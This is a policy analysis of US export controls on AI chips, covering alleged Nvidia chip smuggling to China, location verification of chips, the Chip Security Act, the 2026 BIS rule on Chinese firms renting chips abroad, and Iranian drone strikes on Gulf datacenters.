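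Prosecutors made a more direct allegation on 8 December 2026, when they added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to a prosecutor quoted in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao, who is a fugitive, allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. The three defendants are Shao, Liaw and Chang, and Megaspeed is not charged in this case.

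According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarizes the court papers and Associated Press reporting, Super Micro stopped doing business with Megaspeed around late February 2025 because of compliance concerns. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If this is true, Super Micro's vetting had worked, but the smugglers got around it by using a buyer in an allied country.

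Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers in December 2026 that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips, but he promised to investigate further.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Counting 136,000 chips by hand takes many visits, but with location verification, chips would be checked remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a stored secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

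Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × delay in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, and gets a reply over fiber after 3 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fiber, so a cautious inspector would allow for 450 kilometers, which still rules out China.

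A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows, so a quick response is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow response is ambiguous. If a busy network delayed the Johor chip's response to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, which includes Shenzhen. Inspectors can narrow the area by repeating the test and keeping the fastest response, and by using several servers, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each one.

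The method works less well near China. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city within about 1.3 milliseconds to prove it was outside China. The chip's processing uses up part of that time.

A bigger weakness is that someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake the chip's location, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns. A computer in Johor could then answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to relay each check to the chip and wait for its reply, and the extra delay would reveal the deception. The TEE.fail attack on server processors suggests that key theft is realistic. But a smuggler would have to extract the key from every chip, or find a flaw that exposes many keys at once.

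Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor passes the check even if a Chinese company rents it, which is lawful in some circumstances. It is also hard to tell why a chip fails to respond, because it may be broken, in a warehouse, on a deliberately isolated network, or in China. A useful rule would treat a prolonged failure to respond as a reason to inspect the site and delay the customer's next order.

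The main advantage of regular location checks is speed. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly disappeared within weeks, and the seller's audit took place months later. Location checks could have warned the seller before it shipped the next batch, though they would not have brought back the servers already in China.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Negotiators included it in the annual defense bill they released on 8 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers of Congress still had to vote. Bloomberg expected them to pass the bill within days, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match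 Acts* (2026) reports.

The act's effect will depend on what the Commerce Department chooses to require. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department a year to impose a requirement and let it choose from several options, including location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced and that a year is too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the replicas in the Super Micro case support the objection about inspections. The delay matters because Epoch's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone, although recent arrests may have slowed the trade.

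Nvidia has been more positive about chip tracking in private than its industry association has in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

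Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but it is plausible because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from network delays. Making such software mandatory would be the larger change, since smugglers would not install it voluntarily. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches and hidden access to its chips. A location check needs neither, because it can report where a chip is without letting anyone turn it off.

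### Large campuses and unfamiliar buyers

If the siting argument is right, chips are less likely to be smuggled from the United States and allied countries than from hedging states. The known cases only partly support this.

Some of the smuggling started in the United States. Hao Global was based in Texas, and prosecutors in Florida alleged that a company calling itself a realtor had exported 400 Nvidia A100s. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced chips and that some had leased or resold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States normally needs no export licence, so BIS may not learn about the chips until someone tries to send them abroad.

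But the largest quantities went through Southeast Asia. The Super Micro scheme and Megaspeed's missing chips make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. The United States has far more chips than Southeast Asia, so the difference in risk per chip is probably even larger. This is consistent with the government's decision in November 2026 to require licences for five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

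The type of buyer seems to predict diversion better than the country does. Epoch found that every known case involved a middleman. Large American cloud companies run datacenters in Malaysia too, and none appears in Epoch's list as a smuggler. In the United States, the same companies own most of the chips, while the accused are little-known traders and shell companies. Risky buyers are not always small. Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware within about two years of its founding. A better warning sign is a large order from a company with a short history, unclear customers and no datacenter big enough for the chips.

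Big cloud companies have good reasons not to smuggle. They would lose the income from a running datacenter and could lose access to future chips, and their own monitoring would show any missing machines. Some of their equipment is also hard to move. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the 2025 Gulf deals by pointing out that modern AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor could visit and count the racks. ChinaTalk objected that someone could replace the chips inside the racks with dummies.

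Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different equipment. Nvidia's largest racks hold 72 chips and need liquid cooling, so a smuggler would need a buyer with a suitable building. An ordinary eight-chip server fits in a crate and weighs at most about as much as a large motorcycle. An auditor could address ChinaTalk's objection by running a test program on the chips as well as counting the racks.

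The good record of large campuses is weak evidence about the new ones in the Gulf. G42 had received only a first batch of chips by July 2026, so there have been few chips to divert and little time to detect any diversion. A state-owned operator also differs from Microsoft because its government controls the customs officers and can keep inspectors out. The known cases mostly involve private companies trying to deceive governments, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a government would help smugglers.

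BIS has few people to investigate chip smuggling. A former head of the agency said in 2022 that it had only two people carrying out inspections in China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, also points out that its budget is small compared with the trade it polices. BIS would probably catch more smuggling by sending its few inspectors on surprise visits to unfamiliar buyers with large orders than by having them count racks at Microsoft's datacenters. To make such visits at a state-owned campus in the Gulf, BIS would need to secure the right before the first chips arrive, while the host still has a reason to agree.

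## Limiting Chinese companies' use of chips rented abroad

A company in Beijing can rent all the computing power of a chip in Malaysia, and the chip can still pass every location check. This was usually legal until November 2026 because US export rules applied when somebody shipped a chip or transferred it to a new user, and a customer who rents computing power over a network never receives a chip.

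*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS created this gap itself. In January 2009, BIS advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. Under a similar reading, foreigners could use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it. By 2025, the same reasoning let Chinese developers train models abroad on chips that required a licence for export to China.

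### Suitcases in Malaysia and racks in Jakarta

In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, according to The Wall Street Journal. The drives held training data that would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers planned to train a model there and take its weights back to China.

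Journalists have reported several larger arrangements since then:

- INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought them for about $100 million (The Wall Street Journal, November 2025).
- Tencent was to use most of the 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company (Financial Times, December 2025).
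- ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud (The Wall Street Journal, March 2026).

These deals add up to roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents. If China has 10% of the world's compute, that is 3% to 5% of what it has at home. Chinese companies probably rent much more, because this total includes only the deals that reporters found and leaves out Megaspeed's tens of thousands of GPUs.

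The Tencent deal complicates the siting argument because a Chinese company could rent chips even in Japan, a US treaty ally that was in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The headquarters rule and its missing year

BIS had already stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located.

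In 2025 it became unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that part of the requirement into a new worldwide licensing system, which BIS then announced it would not enforce. This mattered most in places like Malaysia and Singapore, where other buyers needed no licence.

BIS took a year to settle the question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that the requirement still applies because it predates the Diffusion Rule. CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership to the people who ultimately benefit from it. BIS let genuine datacenter operators that were otherwise following the rules keep running and servicing chips already in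 use "until further notice".

The guidance still allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. For example, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent all of them to ByteDance.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule controls chip exports based on how the chips will be used, without redefining renting as an export. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a datacenter in any country if the exporter knows that the datacenter will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

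BIS probably chose this indirect method because its authority over access to chips is less clear than its authority over the chips themselves. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many see as a gap in the agency's powers. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House, would fill that gap.

Several provisions extend the rule beyond the first sale, according to its text and Morrison Foerster's analysis:

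- **Change of use.** An operator may buy chips for local customers and later rent them to Tencent. Export law treats a new use within the same foreign country as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in their racks.
- **Linked datacenters.** Sites count together if their network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system.
- **Indirect access.** A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller.
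- **Foreign-made servers.** Export rules often disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign product. That exception does not apply here.
- **Existing providers.** A datacenter that already serves such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough.
- **Recommender systems.** Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for commercial systems that choose products or posts for their users.

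The rule requires no licence for remote access below the threshold, and BIS reviews applications above it case by case. This is less strict than stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, which is how *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule's aim.

The new requirement also does not cover datacenters in the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has not been exported, so renting it to a Chinese customer does not trigger the requirement. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that chip too.

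Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a separate licence regardless of who the datacenter's customers are. Shipments to buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but according to Stan, exporters must report monthly to use this exemption. The exemption does not cover remote access, so Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence but would need permission to provide Tencent with more than 12,000,000 TPP there.

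The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse export status. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced chips made elsewhere, since a Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips might otherwise order its own.

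### How many chips reach the threshold

The number of chips depends on the model, because TPP measures speed.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | about 40,000 to 60,000 | about 200 to 300 |

The figure for the B300 is a range because the chip is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. BIS uses the highest result, so an operator should assume that about 200 of these chips reach the threshold. They would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

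An operator can therefore cross the threshold without increasing the number of chips it rents out. If it rents 400 H100s to a Chinese customer, it provides about 6.3 million TPP. Replacing them with 400 B300s would raise this to about 16 million or more.

All the deals described above would need a licence if they went ahead on the reported scale. INF Tech's chips come to about 7 times the threshold, and ByteDance's to more than 100 times. The servers in the suitcase case would come to about 3 times the threshold if they held H100s.

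The threshold still allows substantial work, because it limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how long the customer uses it. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Those chips match the H100 for AI arithmetic, so the cluster would have been 2.7 times the threshold. A company that stayed just below the threshold, with 760 H100s, could do the same amount of computing in about five months. That is enough to build a useful model, though not one that could compete with the leading models of 2026.

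It is also unclear whether an operator has to add its Chinese customers' chips together, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "an entity" in one part of its explanation and to "companies" in others. A cautious operator would use the combined total. For ten customers with 100 H100s each, that total would exceed the threshold, even though each customer is far below it.

### What sellers and operators must know

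The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which export law defines broadly. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company ignores warning signs or avoids finding out. A server maker that sells 5,000 chips to a new company in Johor cannot protect itself by not asking who the buyer's customers are. But if the buyer shows it convincing false contracts, the server maker may have done nothing wrong.

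The seller has to judge what the buyer will do with the chips, while the operator can see who is using them. BIS expects both to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. In practice, an operator would need to find out:

1. where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether either has changed since the contract began;
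2. whether the customer resells computing power, and to whom;
3. how much TPP all the covered customers can use across linked sites, with a new calculation whenever the hardware changes;
4. what the chips are doing, if a customer claims the exemption for recommender systems.

The last check is the hardest because the same chips can train different kinds of models. ByteDance, for example, needs recommender systems to choose videos for its users, but it also develops language models. An operator could ask the customer to describe its work and compare the description with patterns of use. To be sure, though, the operator might have to inspect the customer's software, which few customers would welcome.

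### Splitting the work and hiding the owner

A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. Each operator would provide about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold. The developer would have 3,500 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3, and the operators would not necessarily know about one another.

Splitting the work would weaken the rule's effect on inference more than its effect on the largest training runs. Training one large model across distant sites is slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly, while answering users' questions, testing small models and producing training data are easy to divide. BIS could reduce the problem by having operators report large Chinese customers, including those below the threshold, since only BIS could combine the reports.

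Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness because companies can use it to evade the rule at any scale. The company in the suitcase case first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. It then set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent, according to The Wall Street Journal. An operator that checked only the Malaysian registration would have found no link to China. Banks face the same problem with money laundering, and their checks still fail regularly after decades of development.

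Some companies may not need to hide Chinese ties to avoid the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A company that really moves and has no Chinese parent may fall outside the requirement even if its founders, engineers and many of its investors are Chinese. BIS tells operators to look for Chinese control as well as ownership, but control alone doesn't trigger the requirement. It would be hard to write a stricter test that did not also catch companies that have really left China.

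Operators can also restructure legally. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. This could make compliance easier to check, but an operator might also use it to keep each of several groups of chips just below the threshold.

### Reactions in Southeast Asia and Washington

Governments in the region responded cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that datacenter operators should comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of datacenter investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore said it was studying the details. Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore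 studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's datacenter boom.

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that he expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned datacenters, with Malaysia the most affected. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported his comments for the South Korean news site iNews24, adding that Malaysia was already considering a law to supervise datacenters and their use of powerful chips. Such a law could help BIS, because Malaysian officials can demand company records that an American seller cannot get.

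Investors seem to have agreed with Ong at first. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) relays a local report that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the datacenter business, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November. That was the day's low, so it shows alarm more than a considered estimate of the damage.

Chip and cloud companies had benefited from the old rules. When the ByteDance plan became public in March, Nvidia said that export rules allowed cloud companies to build outside controlled countries by design, which was a fair description of the rules then in force. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, so operators that relied on BIS's old advice may face some legal risk. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects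 the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule does not go that far, since BIS can approve any application.

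The timing was partly political. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Stan reports that Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS staff may have trouble interpreting and enforcing a text drafted mainly by other parts of the government.

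### Whether rental gave Washington leverage

There is a strategic argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Washington cannot control a chip once it is in China, whether it was exported under licence or smuggled, but an operator in Malaysia can lock a customer's account in minutes. On this view, rental kept Chinese developers dependent on computing power that Washington could have cut off in a crisis, and restricting it pushes them towards chips that Washington cannot control.

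Renting chips abroad also exposes Chinese developers to the same risk of theft that American companies face in Abu Dhabi, because their data and model weights are stored on someone else's servers.

The argument is much stronger for inference than for training. A company that serves millions of users from Malaysia needs its rented chips every day, so losing them would hurt immediately. If the company only trains a model there, it needs the chips until training ends, and by the time Washington cut it off afterwards, the model would already be in China.

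Washington may also have limited control over these chips. It can give orders to Amazon or Microsoft, but it cannot shut off chips that belong to Indosat or Megaspeed. It would have to persuade those companies or threaten their future supplies, and some might delay long enough for a customer to finish its work. Washington has far more leverage when the chips are rented from an American operator than when they are rented from a little-known company in Singapore.

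This kind of leverage also has a drawback, because Chinese developers can use the chips to improve their models while Washington waits for a crisis. Someone who believes that AI will soon decide the balance of power would probably find that unacceptable, but someone who expects a long competition might accept it, particularly if the alternative is to sell chips to China outright. BIS has been willing to consider such sales of the H200 since January 2026, and a rented H200 would be easier to take back than one sold outright.

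The November rule could preserve some of this leverage, depending on how BIS uses it. BIS could approve rentals for a limited time, require an American operator and ask for records of use. Washington would then know which Chinese companies depended on which datacenters, and could end the arrangement by refusing to renew a licence. But BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so it will probably be more willing to approve rentals for inference. Its decisions on existing providers, which need licences by 17 February 2027, will be the first real evidence of how it will use the rule.

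## Protecting datacenters from military attack

The United States can lose a datacenter abroad to military attack even if the host government keeps its promises and no chips are removed. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones, small propeller aircraft that explode on impact, hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the UAE. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense institute. Russia and Ukraine had already attacked each other's datacenters, but this was probably the first military strike on a large commercial cloud provider.

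### What failed on 1 March

Water used to fight a fire can ruin servers that an explosion did not reach. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted the power supply, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage in some places (quoted in Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

AWS's backup system also failed. Each AWS region has at least three availability zones, which are groups of datacenters with separate power that can take over from one another. This works well against a fire or a power cut, which normally affects only one zone. But the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other, a distance a drone can cover in about half an hour. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Three large Emirati banks reported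 outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem stopped working.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the disruption to banking, payments and ride-hailing lasted more than 24 hours. The datacenters took far longer to recover. On 30 April, AWS said its UAE region still could not reliably support customers' applications. On 15 September, it said it could not restore data stored only in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The whole Bahrain region was offline, and InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there exceeded what AWS's backup design could withstand. Iran had struck Bahrain again by then, so the first attack did not cause all of the damage.

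### Iran's reasons and its later attacks

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Nobody has shown that the damaged sites did such work. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether they did, and suggests other motives, such as scaring off investors, using up Gulf air defenses and disrupting daily life.

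Running military and civilian work in the same datacenter also weakens its legal protection. A civilian datacenter is not a lawful target, but one that runs military software can be, if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Keeping military work out of a commercial site would strengthen its legal claim to protection, but an attacker would have no way to check, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building and can move work elsewhere within minutes.

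Iran made further attacks and threats:

- Its Revolutionary Guard threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, and a day later a strike hit Amazon in Bahrain again (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). The Guard called it retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.
- On 3 April, a Guard general published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. He threatened to attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The Next Web (2026) describes this as the Guard's first threat to destroy a particular installation.
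- In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain in response to American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*). Satellite images showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

### A large target with its machinery outside

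A datacenter campus can cover several square kilometers, never moves and is easy to find on satellite images. Its guards, fences and cameras are designed to stop intruders.

The most vulnerable equipment is usually outside the server halls. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling system has to release into the air. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, told the Financial Times that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Chips switch themselves off when they overheat, so most would survive, but they couldn't run until someone repaired the cooling. Transformers and backup generators also tend to stand in the open, and a large transformer can take two years or more to replace.

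Attackers can also cut a datacenter off from its customers without damaging it. According to CSIS, breaks in four cables under the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

The attacker's weapons are cheap compared with the target. A server hall that draws 20 megawatts would hold 7,200 Nvidia B300s, at the earlier rate of 360,000 per gigawatt. The chips would cost about $220 million at $31,000 each, the average implied by the Super Micro smuggling case. Most estimates of a Shahed drone's price are between $20,000 and $50,000, so the same money would buy 4,400 to 11,000 drones.

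However, only 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched in the war up to 6 May hit something, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). That is about one hit for every 21 drones launched, so each hit cost roughly $400,000 to $1 million in drones, which is still less than half a percent of the value of the chips. A single drone would not destroy the whole hall, but it could put it out of use by hitting the cooling equipment.

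### Dispersal, concrete, interceptors and spare chips

Four people familiar with the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus told Reuters in September that it would probably become a network of datacenters across the country (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). The first gigawatt is expected to stay at its original site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has come under attack. G42, which leads the project, said only that work was going as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

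Dispersing chips across several sites limits how much one attack can destroy, particularly if each site has its own grid connection. But it gives defenders more places to protect and makes it harder to train one large model across all the chips. Sites spread around the UAE would all still be within Iran's range.

**Hardening** includes blast-resistant concrete, backup cooling and underground halls. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains, which the UAE has only in the north and northeast. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that features such as walls and server protection add 5% to 7% to costs, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. That would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for the $30 billion Stargate UAE, or less if the percentage applies only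 to the buildings. Building underground would probably cost much more. Even a buried datacenter has to release its heat at the surface, so some cooling equipment remains exposed.

**Air defense** can protect a particular site or the whole country. Soliman concludes from the war's interception rates, about 95% for drones and 93% for ballistic missiles, that defending AI datacenters is "eminently feasible". Those rates look less reassuring for a single site under a concentrated attack. If defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each drone, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% in an attack with 20 drones and 92% in an attack with 50. To keep that chance below 10% against 50 drones, the defenders would have to stop 99.8% of them. A site with its own guns, jammers and interceptors might do better than the regional average, but Brookings doubts that such measures are reliable against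 sustained swarms of cheap drones. Air defense is also expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 80 to 200 Shaheds, so defenders need cheaper weapons against drones.

**Spare capacity elsewhere** is the only one of these measures that keeps the service running after the defenses fail. AWS said most affected customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not do this because local rules required them to keep their data in the country. Governments could allow emergency copies abroad. Estonia, for example, stores copies of important state data in Luxembourg.

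The amount of spare capacity a company needs depends on how many sites share the work. A company with two equal datacenters can lose one without reducing service only if it normally leaves half of its chips idle. With ten equal sites, it needs to keep only a tenth idle, though even that is difficult when customers are waiting for chips. Instead of leaving the reserve idle, a developer could use it for research that it is willing to interrupt.

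An AI developer would probably lose less data than AWS's bank customers did, because it can keep copies of its model weights in several countries. It would mostly lose computing power, since it could send users' questions to other datacenters and restart a training run from the last saved version.

### Insurers and investors

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. According to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*, Amazon gave customers credits worth about $150 million after the drone strikes, and its insurance did not cover the damage. Lawyers writing for Hart Energy (2026) see a credible argument that the exclusion doesn't apply in Gulf states that are not parties to the war, so some owners there may still be able to claim.

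Owners can buy separate war insurance, but its price in the Gulf rose by 1,900%, according to Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. A developer that would have paid $5 million a year would now pay $100 million. Insurers already had about $50 billion of such policies in the Middle East at the old prices. Shipowners also faced higher premiums, but unlike datacenter owners, they could move their assets out of danger.

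Investors disagreed about how much the war mattered. In March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that many expected companies to stay in the region but store data in more places, which would benefit Europe. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed a $20 billion datacenter partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. An adviser to Gulf datacenter operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait.

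OpenAI was supposed to take 20% of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may have made OpenAI cautious, but the company has also pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, so it could have had other reasons.

### When a loyal host is the reason for the attack

Aschenbrenner's version of the siting argument was mainly about what a host government might do. The attack on 1 March came from a third country, which was firing at its Gulf neighbors because they hosted American forces. The host governments, the UAE and Bahrain, did not take or copy anything.

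The risk of attack complicates the criteria for judging hosts, because a defense agreement with Washington or an American base makes a government less likely to turn against the United States but more likely to become a target for America's enemies. The UAE's support for the United States in the war counted in its favor politically but made its datacenters less safe. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating datacenter investment as a loyalty test and then using the sites for military purposes.

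Destroying a datacenter would help China much less than seizing it, because China would not get the chips. On the earlier scale, destroying a 1-gigawatt campus would reduce the American lead in compute from 6.7 to between 6.3 and 6.5. Either seizure or destruction would badly hurt the owner and its customers, but destroying one campus would barely affect the competition between the two countries.

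Supporters of Gulf datacenters can also point out that construction continued after the strikes. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, said it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, where Amazon announced a further 50 megawatts. The US government eased chip exports to the UAE four months after the strikes. These decisions show that the governments and some companies consider the risk acceptable, but Gulf leaders also have political reasons to keep building, and the chip decision was partly a reward for the UAE's help in the war.

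Soliman argues that the Gulf's money, cheap energy and location are unchanged, and that threats can strengthen an industry. His best example is Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip factories under the threat of invasion. But China has not bombed those factories, and their success has left the world dependent on a place that is hard to defend.

American datacenters are vulnerable too. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California, and in 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who had tried to buy explosives to blow up an Amazon datacenter in Virginia. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and used them to destroy bombers thousands of kilometers inside Russia, so distance from the front does not fully protect a site. But a datacenter in Virginia is out of range of Iran's Shaheds, and any government that attacked it would risk a war with the United States. Iran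 had less to lose when it struck the Gulf sites because it was already at war with the United States.

### A promise to defend compute abroad

If the United States comes to rely on datacenters abroad, it may have to defend them, as Brookings warns. CSIS made a similar argument about the Gulf shortly before the war. Large AI datacenters in the Middle East would tie Washington to the region, as oil did, even though the administration's 2025 security strategy described it as less important than other regions.

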